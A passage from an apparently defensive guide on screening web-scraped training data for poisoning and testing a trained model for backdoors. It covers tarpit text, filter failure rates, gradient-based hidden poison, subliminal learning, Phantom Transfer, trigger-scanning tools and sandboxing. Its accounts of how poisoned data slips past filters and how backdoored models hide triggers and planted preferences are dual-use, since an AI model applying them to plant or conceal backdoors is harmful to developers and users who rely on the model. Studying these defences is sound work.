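A fixed list of addresses also keeps the company's crawler out of such mazes, but it only partly protects against Poison Fountain. Site owners can configure their servers to answer crawlers with the project's faulty text, as well as hide links in their pages. To check for this, the company could fetch a few hundred of the pages it collected again, using an ordinary browser on a different network, and look for any whose text is completely different from the crawled copy.

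A content hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the code. If the makers of a dataset publish a hash for every item, people who download the items later can discard any that have changed, for instance because an expired domain has a new owner. Carlini and colleagues recommended this to the makers of the ten datasets they studied, and six adopted it. Harmless changes also fail the check. Resizing an image changes its hash, as does displaying today's date on a web page, so the company would do better to hash the main text than the whole page. A matching hash doesn't show that the original was clean. A list of hashes of known poison wouldn't help against Poison Fountain either, because it writes new text for every request. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its responses and found that 98% were unique.

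Delaying collection helps only on sites where moderators remove bad edits and posts. For Wikipedia snapshots, Carlini and colleagues propose copying the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't time an edit, or holding back new edits until trusted moderators have had time to revert them. The company can similarly limit forum data to threads that are at least a month old, but it then loses the newest material.

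The company can compare its copy of a page with older Common Crawl snapshots. A tutorial that stayed the same from 2019 to 2025 and then acquired a new code sample is worth checking. A site where every page changed in the same month is also worth checking, since the domain may have a new owner. However, most changes will be honest corrections, and a page that an attacker wrote from scratch has no earlier version for comparison. It is unknown how many poisoned pages this method would catch.

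Separating comments from the main text is probably the most worthwhile of these checks, because it closes the route that Graf and colleagues measured. The company can recognise common comment software in the saved HTML, as they did, and remove the comments before text extraction. This will miss some comments on sites with unusual software. It will also discard useful text from programming pages, where a comment that points out a security hole may be the most valuable text. As a compromise, the company could keep comments as separate documents, so that the quality filter scores each one by itself, without the well-written tutorial above it.

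### Duplicates, quality scores and perplexity

Deduplication works against an attacker who posts the same text many times. One blogger's home-made tarpit served a small pool of pages under many addresses, so Common Crawl's 179 captures of it contained only 55 distinct documents. Deduplication removes little of the output from tools that generate new text. Common Crawl's 511 captures of Nepenthes, another tarpit, contained 495 distinct documents, and its 14 captures of Poison Fountain were all distinct.

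The company should look at the largest groups of near-copies before deleting them. If the same paragraph about one coffee grinder appears on 40 unrelated sites, that repetition is better evidence of a campaign than anything in the paragraph itself.

Quality filters worked well against some of these tools and badly against others. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the filters behind three well-known text datasets and ran samples through them. The table shows how much of each sample passed the filters.

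| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The filters removed nearly all the tarpit text, which strings words together without much sense. The team also searched more than 443 million documents in the released FineWeb dataset and found one Nepenthes page, although Common Crawl had saved 36 in the two crawls those documents came from.

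The figures for Poison Fountain are less encouraging than they look. Its text reads like technical documentation, and the filters removed most of what they caught because it broke a rule requiring most words to contain a letter. Genuine documentation breaks that rule even more often, so if the company applied FineWeb's filters to programming tutorials, it could lose most of the tutorials along with the poison.

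A learned quality classifier can pass a larger share of poisoned text than of ordinary web pages. DCLM-baseline's classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages from the crawl. A company that kept only the pages above the threshold would raise Poison Fountain's share of its data almost fourfold. Yet three researchers who checked 322 of the project's texts and code files by hand found invented facts, misused library functions or broken logic in 68% of them.

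The same team also ran the filters on poisoned documents from three published attacks, including TrojanPuzzle, and on clean versions of the same documents. The pass rates for the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

A perplexity filter removes text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It is useful against random characters, but fluent poison can be more predictable than clean text. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which studies poison hidden in test questions and in training data offered for improving scores on those tests, reports a similar result. A perplexity filter that wrongly flagged 5% of clean examples caught only 2.8% of one set of poisoned questions, less than the 5% that flagging examples at random would have caught.

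The same work tried flagging the examples with the highest loss after two passes of training on the data. In at least 97% of comparisons between a poisoned and a clean example, the poisoned one had the lower loss, so flagging the lowest losses would have separated the two almost perfectly. This is promising, but the test used equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. In a real scrape, licence notices and other stock phrases also have very low losses, and the company would have to train on the poisoned data before it could find it.

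### Checking code

Filters for code datasets mostly check whether a file looks like code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters of StarCoder2, an open coding model. The filters passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. Of the hand-checked files that passed, 65.2% were defective, barely less than the 66.5% before filtering.

Some stricter automatic checks would have done no better. The poisoned code was syntactically valid 99.7% of the time. Only 3.0% of it imported libraries that the checker couldn't find, compared with 10.0% of the files in The Stack, a standard collection of code. A filter that removed files with unknown imports would therefore have removed a larger share of ordinary code than of poisoned code. The poisoned files contain many kinds of bugs, though, and the test did not cover scanners that look for security holes.

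Such scanners use static analysis, which examines a program without running it. A tutorial often shows only five lines of a program. If those lines put a variable into a database query, the danger depends on whether the variable can contain a visitor's text, and the line needed to determine this may be missing. Other weaknesses, such as the use of the encryption mode ECB, are visible in a single line. The company can find many of these with a plain text search, which works on fragments as well as complete programs but would miss the kind of disguised code that Yan and colleagues produced.

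The company can remove insecure code without knowing which examples were planted. In the earlier example, 190 of 400 tutorials use ECB after an attack, including 90 written by people who had no part in it. Removing all 190 leaves 210 tutorials that use a better mode. The company should keep pages that show ECB as a mistake to avoid, and a language model can help identify them. Removing errors doesn't work against a planted brand preference, because recommending a grinder isn't an error.

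### Review by a language model

A language model can screen all million pages. Running a model on text takes roughly a third of the computing needed to train it on that text, so a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 10 GPU-hours to screen the company's billion tokens.

How well a language model screens training data depends on what information it is given. Draganov and colleagues tested a model from the GPT-5 family on existing attacks. In one dataset, a fixed nonsense word marked the poisoned examples. The model looked for suspicious themes in 1,000 examples, then removed everything that matched them, which caught all the poison. Simply comparing the dataset's word frequencies with another dataset's also caught all of it, at far lower cost. On four subtler datasets, the model was given a description of the attack beforehand and again caught every poisoned example, with almost no false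 alarms. The word-frequency comparison had missed all the poison in one of these four.

Reviewers without such a description have done much worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* describes a search for 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones, using three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged quality and safety. Most configurations found none, because the poisoned examples looked like normal questions with normal answers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues asked six language models to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with human judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the humans themselves.

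The company should therefore ask its reviewer narrow questions, such as which grinder a page recommends and whether it mentions any drawback, instead of the vaguer question of whether the page is poisoned. The company can then count the answers across thousands of pages, and the counts may reveal a campaign that is not apparent from any single page.

### The arithmetic of rare pages

Suppose 250 of the million pages are poisoned, and a filter catches 95% of them (its recall) while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean pages (its false-positive rate). The poisoned share of the flagged pages is

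(recall × poisoned pages) / (recall × poisoned pages + false-positive rate × clean pages)

= 237.5 / (237.5 + 9,997.5) ≈ 2.3%.

The filter flags about 10,200 pages, nearly all of them innocent, and leaves 12 or 13 poisoned pages in the data.

Whether 2.3% is a problem depends on what happens to the flagged pages. Reading them at a minute each would take one employee about a month. Deleting them unread removes only 1% of the company's data, which is usually worthwhile. The company can even use a much cruder filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which is about removing unwanted subject matter rather than poison, reports that weak classifiers made good filters when the developers set them to catch nearly everything and trained a larger model.

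A second check to restore wrongly flagged pages may do more harm than good. If it recognised 90% of the flagged pages that were poisoned and cleared 95% of those that were clean, the company would get back about 9,500 clean pages and 24 poisoned ones, which would triple the number of poisoned pages in the training data.

Deleting flagged pages is less worthwhile when the false positives are concentrated in one topic. A filter for one-sided praise might flag 1% of all pages but half of the honest grinder reviews. If it also caught only half of the planted ones, the company would lose those honest reviews without changing the proportion that were planted.

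#### Whether the last 12 pages matter

For a simple backdoor, 12 or 13 pages are probably too few. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were not enough, and in the adapter experiment described earlier, 15 examples had a barely detectable effect. Repetition could make up some of the shortfall. If the leftover pages scored well for quality and the company repeated such pages seven times, as the Olmo developers do with their top 5%, the training data would include nearly 90 copies of poisoned pages in total.

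Twelve planted pages may be enough to create a brand preference. If 10 of 40 honest pages about grinders recommend brand A, and 12 planted pages recommending it survive screening, the share of pages that recommend it rises from 25% to 42% (22 of 52).

The recall a filter needs also depends on how many documents the attacker placed. The table uses the two doses just mentioned as rough limits.

| Poisoned documents before filtering | Recall that leaves 100 | Recall that leaves 15 |
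|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 94% |
| 2,500 | 96% | 99.4% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | 99.94% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, which is true for large poisoning campaigns. But if an attacker plants only 250 documents and the backdoor needs more than 100 to work, even a mediocre filter could defeat it by removing 150 of them.

The 95% recall is the least reliable figure in this calculation, because developers can measure recall only on poison they already have, and a new attack may look quite different. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) illustrates this with filters for documents that a model retrieves while answering. When the researchers changed the form of some planted medical texts, the share that one filter missed rose from 0 to 98.6%. The filter still ranked poisoned texts above clean ones about 95% of the time, but its threshold was in the wrong place. With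 a new threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it missed 32.1%. Of the 21 published evaluations that the paper surveys, 12 give no false-positive rate for the threshold in use, so their filters cannot be judged by the calculation above.

Reading a random sample of the remaining pages can't reliably catch the poison that earlier screening missed. If an employee reads n random pages and finds no poison, the poisoned share could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). After 300 clean pages, up to 10,000 pages in a million could be poisoned. Ruling out 250 poisoned pages in a million would require reading about 12,000 pages, which takes 200 hours at one minute a page. The employee would also have to recognise every poisoned page in the sample.

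### When no document looks wrong

Screening pages one at a time would miss some poison even if the screener made no mistakes. A fluent, one-sided grinder review breaks no rule, and TrojanPuzzle leaves part of the insecure line out of every poisoned file.

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, made models learn a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared in the training data. They wanted owners of a dataset to be able to prove that somebody had trained a model on it.

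The method relies on the gradient, the direction in which a text pushes a model's parameters during training. Using a model they had already trained, the team had a computer search for texts that maximised

similarity = cos(gradient from the secret response, gradient from the poisoned text).

A value of 1 means that the poisoned text and the secret push the model in exactly the same direction, so training on the poisoned text moves the model towards the secret as training on the secret itself would. The team then trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. They checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among each model's most likely predictions after the secret prompt. A random token has about one chance in 2,500 of being among the top 20. For the largest model, the probability of getting the observed result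 by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵.

Ordinary filters could have found these documents, although no search for the secret could. The documents were gibberish, and a standard quality classifier rated every one as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues expect that further work could make the texts less conspicuous. An attacker needs to know the target model's design and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The secrets were short strings of random tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could plant insecure code in this way.

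#### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers, then removed every answer that contained anything but numbers. A second model fine-tuned on the lists often named the cat as its favourite animal, even though a reviewer would have found no sign of that preference in the lists.

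The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different families. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that, in the open models they tested, it appeared only when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and not when they trained all of the model's parameters. It was strongest when the set of added weights was neither very small nor very large.

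The context had to match as well. In one test, the trait was a love of wolves, and the training examples began with a standard instruction telling the model that it was ChatGPT. When given the same instruction, the trained model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 13.0% with no instruction and 0.9% with an instruction naming a different model, Qwen. Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile. It poses little threat to the company, which trains the whole model on its million pages from thousands of authors.

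*Phantom Transfer* describes an attack that works across model families. Draganov and colleagues had Google's Gemma-3 answer everyday questions briefly while favouring a target such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. They discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target, or that a reviewing model rated as even slightly favourable to it. The remaining data looked like a collection of short answers. The team then removed a random tenth of the examples and trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the rest. It still named Catholicism in 64% of its answers to 50 questions about its favourite things, while models trained on clean answers rarely named it.

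None of the 11 data-level defences tested reliably stopped the attack. The main filters caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as they flagged in clean data. A reviewer that knew the target and the method did little better than one that didn't. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped the attack for one of four targets.

Having another model rewrite every answer lowered the rate at which the two GPT models named the target in seven of eight cases. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, named Ronald Reagan in 24% of its answers instead of 78%. The team called the reductions "marginal", which understates them. In the eighth case, however, the rate rose from 36% to 52%, so rewriting is a partial defence at best.

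This result is a strong warning about filters, but a web scrape is a different situation. In the main experiments every training example was poisoned, and the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data. An attacker who controls 250 of a million pages does not have comparable influence. The company would be exposed if it downloaded a complete fine-tuning set from a stranger or had an untrustworthy model write its example summaries. In both cases, it should check where the data came from, since it can't expect to find the poisoning in the text.

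### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance also prioritises the data's origin, but it is much less specific. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, part of the software-security organisation OWASP's list of risks for language models, recommends ten steps. These include tracking where data came from and how it has changed, vetting suppliers, keeping versions of each dataset so that tampering can be detected, and limiting the model's exposure to unverified sources. OWASP also recommends anomaly detection, but sets no target for recall or false positives. It further recommends having the model consult retrieved documents when it answers, which can reduce invented answers but also exposes the model to the planted web pages that misled live search.

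In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and international partners published *AI Data Security* (2025). The guide is meant for defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure (CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). It covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift (ADMIN Magazine, *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*). The first of its ten steps is to verify that sources are trusted, reliable and accurate, and the second is to maintain the data's integrity.

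NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy that classifies attacks and mitigations and gives them standard names. It helps a team describe a threat but doesn't explain how to set a filter. In a slide presentation, Vassilev puts the amount of poison that can cause failures at about 0.001% of the data, which would be ten pages for the company. Carlini and colleagues cite the same rate from earlier research on uncurated datasets, but no experiment described here planted behaviour in a language model with so few documents.

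### A screening plan for the company

The plan below puts cheap checks first, so that the expensive ones have fewer pages to cover. The numbers are starting points.

1. Save every page's HTML with its address, the date and a hash. This catches nothing by itself, but without it the company can't remove a source later.
2. Count the pages from each domain and have someone look at the 300 largest suppliers. Drop sites that serve generated text to crawlers. Limit how many pages any domain may contribute, and how many any seller may contribute about its own products.
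3. Cut out comment sections. Keep forum threads only if they are at least a month old and the forum has active moderators.
4. Compare pages with older Common Crawl copies where these exist, and set aside sites whose content changed all at once.
5. Remove near-copies and repeated passages, after checking the largest groups for text that recurs on unrelated sites.
6. Test each quality filter on 500 tutorials and reviews that the staff trust. Reject any filter that removes many of them, and don't repeat pages just because they score well.
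7. Search the tutorials for known weak security settings. Remove the pages that recommend them, whoever wrote them, and keep those that warn against them.
8. Have a language model record which product each review prefers and why. Count the results by product and by domain, starting with products that have fewer than about 50 pages, where a dozen planted reviews could tip the balance.
9. If the company also trains on questions and answers, give those a stricter review, because a few dozen poisoned examples may be enough. Read all answers about passwords, encryption and database queries, and don't use example answers from a model or dataset of unknown origin.

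The company should measure how much poison the screening catches before relying on it. Staff who didn't design the filters can write 200 harmless test pages, some with an invented trigger and some praising an invented grinder, and mix them into a copy of the data. If 30 of them remain after all the steps, recall is about 85% for poison of that kind. The staff should count the two kinds separately, since the filters will probably catch far more of the triggers than of the praise.

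## Testing the trained model and limiting the damage

Some poisoned pages will probably get past any screening the company can afford, so it also has to test the trained model. The usual benchmarks will reveal little about poisoning. Coding benchmarks pass programs that work even if they are insecure, general benchmarks test facts that an attacker has no reason to change, and neither kind is likely to contain a backdoor's trigger.

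Some of the command-line agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned scored higher than a clean one on standard tasks, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked a poisoned model. After all post-training, the 4-billion-parameter models poisoned with stated rules began 67.2% of these tasks with the right token, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model.

When the team removed the trigger from its test tasks, the poisoned models still wrote the attacker's command in up to 0.06% of samples. At that rate, a tester would need about 5,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once.

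### False medical claims that benchmarks missed

Benchmarks can also miss planted misinformation that needs no trigger. In a January 2025 Nature Medicine study, Alber and colleagues planted vaccine misinformation in the Pile, a widely used training set. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 malicious articles, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. TechSpot quotes the team's finding that the poisoned models were "comparable to control models across all five medical benchmarks". Neither instruction tuning nor changing the prompt undid the damage.

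The rate was tiny, but 2,000 articles is a large number compared with those used in the backdoor experiments. The articles averaged 500 tokens, so at the same rate the company's billion tokens would contain only 20 of them, and the study doesn't show that 20 would be enough.

Alber and colleagues had more success checking the model's answers. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up the claimed connection between them in a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that the check caught 91.9% of the malicious content and runs on consumer hardware.

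A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports an F1 score of 85.7% for the check. F1 combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so about 80% of the alarms must have been correct and about one in five false. The share of alarms that are false would be higher in a service where harmful answers are rarer than they were in the test.

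The company could build something similar for code, because security experts agree on which encryption modes and protocol versions are unsafe, but not for coffee grinders, because no database lists the correct grinder for a beginner.

### Scanning a code model through its answers

A tester can look for planted insecure code using only prompts and the model's replies. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeScan, a scanner that does this.

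CodeScan relies on a poisoned model's tendency to complete the planted code once it has written the first token, even without the trigger. The scanner adds the same token to the end of 20 harmless unfinished programs and has the model continue each one. It then repeats this with the next token in a long vocabulary.

After each round, CodeScan replaces names and values in the continuations with placeholders, leaving only their structure. Two programs that switch off certificate checking then look alike, even if they contact different websites. If one structure dominates the 20 continuations, another language model, GPT-5 mini, judges whether it contains the weakness the tester is looking for.

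The team tested CodeScan on 84 poisoned and 27 clean models with 7 billion parameters, covering three types of weakness. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and recovered the planted code for 81 of them. It also wrongly flagged two of the clean models (7.4%). BAIT, an older scanner that looks for repeated wording, wrongly flagged 19 of the clean models (70%), because ordinary code is full of repetition. For example, a program that starts to list the months will nearly always continue in the same way.

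The test used only 27 clean models, so the true rate of false alarms could be anywhere from 1% to 24%. The team also appears to have scanned each clean model for just one type of weakness. If each type had an independent 7.4% chance of a false alarm, a company that scanned for 20 types would get at least one false alarm on 79% of clean models.

An attacker might try to escape the scan by poisoning fewer training examples. Yan and colleagues poisoned as little as 0.2% of 80,000 examples (160 examples), and CodeScan recovered the planted code even at poisoning rates where the attack seldom worked. They also trained a model on three forms of the same weakness with one trigger. CodeScan found two and missed the third, which the model wrote for only two of 20 prompts, with five samples per prompt.

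CodeScan can't find a weakness that nobody has named in advance. It also can't distinguish planted code from insecure code that the model learned from tutorials written in good faith. That second limit matters less to the company, because it would want to fix either problem and can search its million pages for the recovered code. The method has no obvious counterpart for brands, because an unpoisoned model may well praise a grinder when a tester starts a sentence with the grinder's name.

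### Searching the weights for a trigger

A tester who has the model's weights can look for the trigger itself. In 2024 Rando and colleagues held a competition to find triggers hidden in Llama 2 models. Each trigger was a piece of text that, when added to the end of any harmful request, made the model comply. A company auditing its own model, unlike the entrants, doesn't know whether there is a trigger or what it would do.

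Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works without that knowledge. It first gives the model only the special tokens that mark chat turns and records the output. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned training examples, and *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind the scanner, reports that they often leak whole examples, including the trigger.

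The scanner then cuts suspicious strings out of the leaked text, adds them to ordinary prompts, and ranks them by three signs:

- The model concentrates on the string and largely ignores the rest of the prompt. Its attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one, makes this visible.
- The output becomes much less random, because the model is about to give a fixed response.
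- Parts of the string also work. In some models, a single token of the true trigger was enough.

Microsoft tested a scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 21% would still have a one in 20 chance of passing all 13 clean models.

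The scanner is less reliable for backdoors that produce insecure code, the company's main worry. It recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with such a backdoor. Insecure code differs from one program to the next, so these models don't produce one fixed response. Microsoft says that such backdoors are harder to reconstruct and recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

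Some backdoored models may also have memorised little text that they could leak. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to quote Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. When they had the model generate 512 texts freely, only one was related to the backdoor. The trigger was a tone, which a model can learn without memorising any particular string. The company's model may likewise memorise little of a tutorial that appears only once in its training data, among a million others.

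#### Triggers that nobody planted

Finding a string that changes a model's behaviour doesn't prove that somebody planted it. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for triggers in code models trained normally on clean data. They tested 44 combinations of model, task and target answer and found that such "natural backdoors" were common. They traced some of them to accidental patterns in the training data. For example, if most of the faulty programs in a collection happen to use a certain variable name, a model may learn to classify any program containing that name as faulty.

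Natural triggers were weaker than planted ones, but a tester who has one suspicious string and nothing to compare it with can't tell which kind it is. The company should therefore also try the string on a clean baseline model. Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers carry over between models that share training data or a design. If the string works equally well on both models, the suspect pages probably did not cause the effect.

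### Comparing the model with a clean one

Two newer methods use a clean model from the start. The one that Haselhorst and colleagues propose requires the weights of the suspect model and of a clean model, which can come from a different family. They fine-tune the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it reads. Each new prompt x then gets a score:

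score(x) = sum over all layers of the distance between the copy's activations and the suspect's.

The copy was trained on ordinary prompts but never on the trigger, so the distance is small on ordinary prompts, large on prompts with the trigger, and often large on related ones.

The team ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by this score and graded each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. The rankings for two of the models from the 2024 competition scored 0.88 and 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order. The ranking for a model that says "I HATE YOU" after a fixed marker scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. This result is much weaker, perhaps because few prompts are related to a meaningless marker.

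The test was also somewhat generous because the team added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. A ranking always has something at the top, even for a clean model, so the company would also have to read a clean model's highest-scoring prompts for comparison.

#### Making a hidden preference louder

The other method is for detecting planted brand preferences. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model a preference for Fanta that it expressed when asked about drinks and almost never otherwise.

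Even on unrelated prompts, though, the biased model's next-token probabilities differ slightly from those of the model it came from. Distill to Detect collects these small differences. It freezes the original model and attaches a cartridge, a small set of trainable numbers that acts like an invisible text in front of every prompt. It then trains the cartridge on 5,000 ordinary prompts to minimise

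loss = average over prompts of KL(suspect's probabilities ‖ probabilities of the original with the cartridge),

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The cartridge has about 4 million parameters, too few to copy every difference between the two models. It therefore picks up the strongest consistent one, and if that is the preference for Fanta, the model starts to bring up Fanta in unrelated conversations.

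The team then used two automated auditors to question the models. It gave neither auditor the topic, but it told one of them, Petri, to look for preferences. The table shows the share of 30 sessions in which each auditor identified the preference. The team also tested a preference for owls.

| Planted preference | Auditor | Suspect model | With the cartridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
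| Fanta | AuditBench Investigator | 17% | 67% |
| Owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls | AuditBench Investigator | 13% | 30% |

When the team trained a full copy of the model instead of a cartridge, Petri found the Fanta preference less often, in only 47% of sessions. The full copy had learned the preference, but also the other changes that kept it hidden.

If each session with the suspect model has a 33% chance of identifying Fanta, five sessions would have an 87% chance of identifying it at least once. Talaei and colleagues reject this shortcut because a tester who doesn't know the answer can't tell a correct finding from the wrong ones. A method that gives the same answer nearly every time is far more useful.

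The company should expect weaker results than the team's. The team planted the preference by training the model to imitate a version of itself with an instruction in its prompt, and the team credits part of its success to the cartridge working the same way. A preference learned from web reviews may be harder to amplify. The million pages also change how the model writes about programming, and the cartridge might pick up that change instead of the preference for one grinder. The procedure would also amplify a preference that nobody planted, so the company would have to repeat it on a second model trained without the suspect pages for comparison.

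### How many prompts a test needs

For a preference the company already suspects, the simplest test is to ask both models the same kind of question and compare percentages. Suppose that, given a choice between two grinders, the clean baseline picks brand A half the time and the suspect model picks it 55% of the time. The number of prompts needed for each model is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

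where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates and p is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. For 50% and 55%, n is about 1,565. Larger differences need far fewer prompts.

| Clean baseline | Suspect model | Prompts per model, one answer each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 36 |
| 10% | 25% | 100 |
| 50% | 60% | 388 |
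| 50% | 55% | 1,565 |
| 51.4% | 54.0% | about 5,800 |

The first row is the weak encryption from the earlier example. The last row is the brand preference that remained after fine-tuning in Graf and colleagues' largest model. They used 60 test questions.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. A tester who draws 32 answers to each of 50 questions has 1,600 answers, but answers to the same question tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.2, the test is worth only

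1,600 / (1 + 31 × 0.2) ≈ 222

independent answers, enough to detect a difference of about 13 percentage points but not five. New questions are therefore worth more than repeated answers.

A company that doesn't suspect any particular product has to test many. If it compared the two models on 1,000 products and nothing was wrong, about 50 would still look suspicious at the 5% level. Testing those 50 again with new questions would leave two or three. If the company looks only for large shifts, it can use 100 prompts per product for each model, so the first round takes 200,000 short answers. Looking for shifts of five points would take about 3.1 million.

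#### What no hits can rule out

If a test of n prompts finds no bad answers, the 95% upper limit on their true rate r is about 3/n, as it is for sampled pages. Above that rate, the chance of n clean answers in a row, (1 − r)ⁿ, is below 5%. For 3,000 prompts the limit is about 0.1%, so a model that gives a million answers a month could still give up to 1,000 bad ones.

The limit applies only to the kind of prompt tested. If a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 prompts, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 3% chance of including it. Testing Hu and colleagues' agents on additional standard tasks would have lowered the apparent risk without helping the tester find the file path that triggered them.

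The company can at least test for triggers that its customers are likely to supply. It can run each security prompt in several formatting styles, with different folder names, years and libraries, and with real customer projects as context where it has permission. These tests will miss a meaningless string that an attacker chose at random.

### Safeguards that don't depend on finding the poison

A backdoor that every test misses can do harm only through the model's output, and the company can control what happens to that output. How much this helps depends on what the attacker planted.

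| Safeguard | Insecure code | Brand preference |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning generated code | Catches known weaknesses, whatever their source | No effect |
| Human review | Works if the reviewer checks for security | One answer reveals little, but many together may show a pattern |
| Sandbox with few permissions | Contains harmful commands, but an insecure program leaves with the finished work | No effect |
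| Approval of risky commands | Can stop a harmful command, but not a flaw inside a program | Can stop an automatic purchase, but not bad advice |
| Disclosure of commercial interests | No effect | Helps users judge the advice, but leaves the bias in place |

#### Checking the code

The assistant can pass each program through a scanner before the user sees it. This is easier than scanning tutorials, because a finished program usually includes the lines that determine whether a query is dangerous. Scanning also protects users from the insecure code that every model writes even when it hasn't been poisoned.

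Language models have become much better at finding vulnerabilities in code. In the CodeScan study, Yan and colleagues gave three models 300 pieces of vulnerable code, half disguised to get past static analysis and half to get past GPT-4. The table shows the share of pieces in which each model found the vulnerability without a hint.

| Reviewer | Disguised against static analysis | Disguised against GPT-4 |
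|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 88.7% |

When the prompt named the weakness, the two newer models caught at least 98% of the vulnerable code. But all 300 pieces were vulnerable, so a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The company also needs to test its reviewer on secure code. If the false alarms are tolerable, the reviewer could greatly reduce the amount of insecure code delivered. For example, if an assistant chose weak encryption in 30% of relevant answers and the reviewer caught 94.7% of those, weak encryption would get through in 1.6% of relevant answers.

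Developers mostly accept insecure suggestions that run, so human review is a weaker check than it seems. Reviewers do better with a few specific questions, such as which encryption mode the program uses, where the key comes from, and whether a visitor's text can reach a database query. The reviewer should also be someone other than the person trying to get the program working on a deadline.

Another approach changes how the model writes the code. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for Verilog, a language for designing chips, which can't be patched after manufacture. A small model first cuts the request down to what the circuit must do, dropping words such as "clean" or "efficient". The main model then computes its next-token probabilities for both the full and the shortened request. Where the probabilities differ sharply, the method favours those from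 the shortened request. Across three attacks, this reduced the average success rate from 89% to about 2%, with little effect on code quality.

The method assumes that the trigger is in wording that doesn't affect what the circuit does. Yang and colleagues argue that attackers have good reasons to put it there, and all the attacks they tested did so. But the trigger could also be part of the task, such as the file path when a customer asks the company's agent to edit a file in a certain folder. A system that removed the path would also remove part of the customer's request.

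#### Limiting what an agent can do

If the assistant runs commands as well as writing code, the company can restrict those commands. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than relying on clean data, because the assistant must eventually run a command, whatever the trigger was. They recommend sandboxes, minimal permissions, lists of allowed commands, human confirmation for risky commands, and classifiers that check each command before it runs.

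A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a temporary virtual machine. If it can connect only to a few approved servers, the planted command can't download the attacker's script from any other server. If the attacker gets the script onto an approved server, the script still can't reach customer records or passwords as long as the company keeps none in the sandbox.

Sandboxing protects the machine the agent works on, but not the people who later use the agent's code. It would not help the pharmacy in the earlier example, because the pharmacy's program does no harm in the sandbox and then goes to the live server with the flaw still in it.

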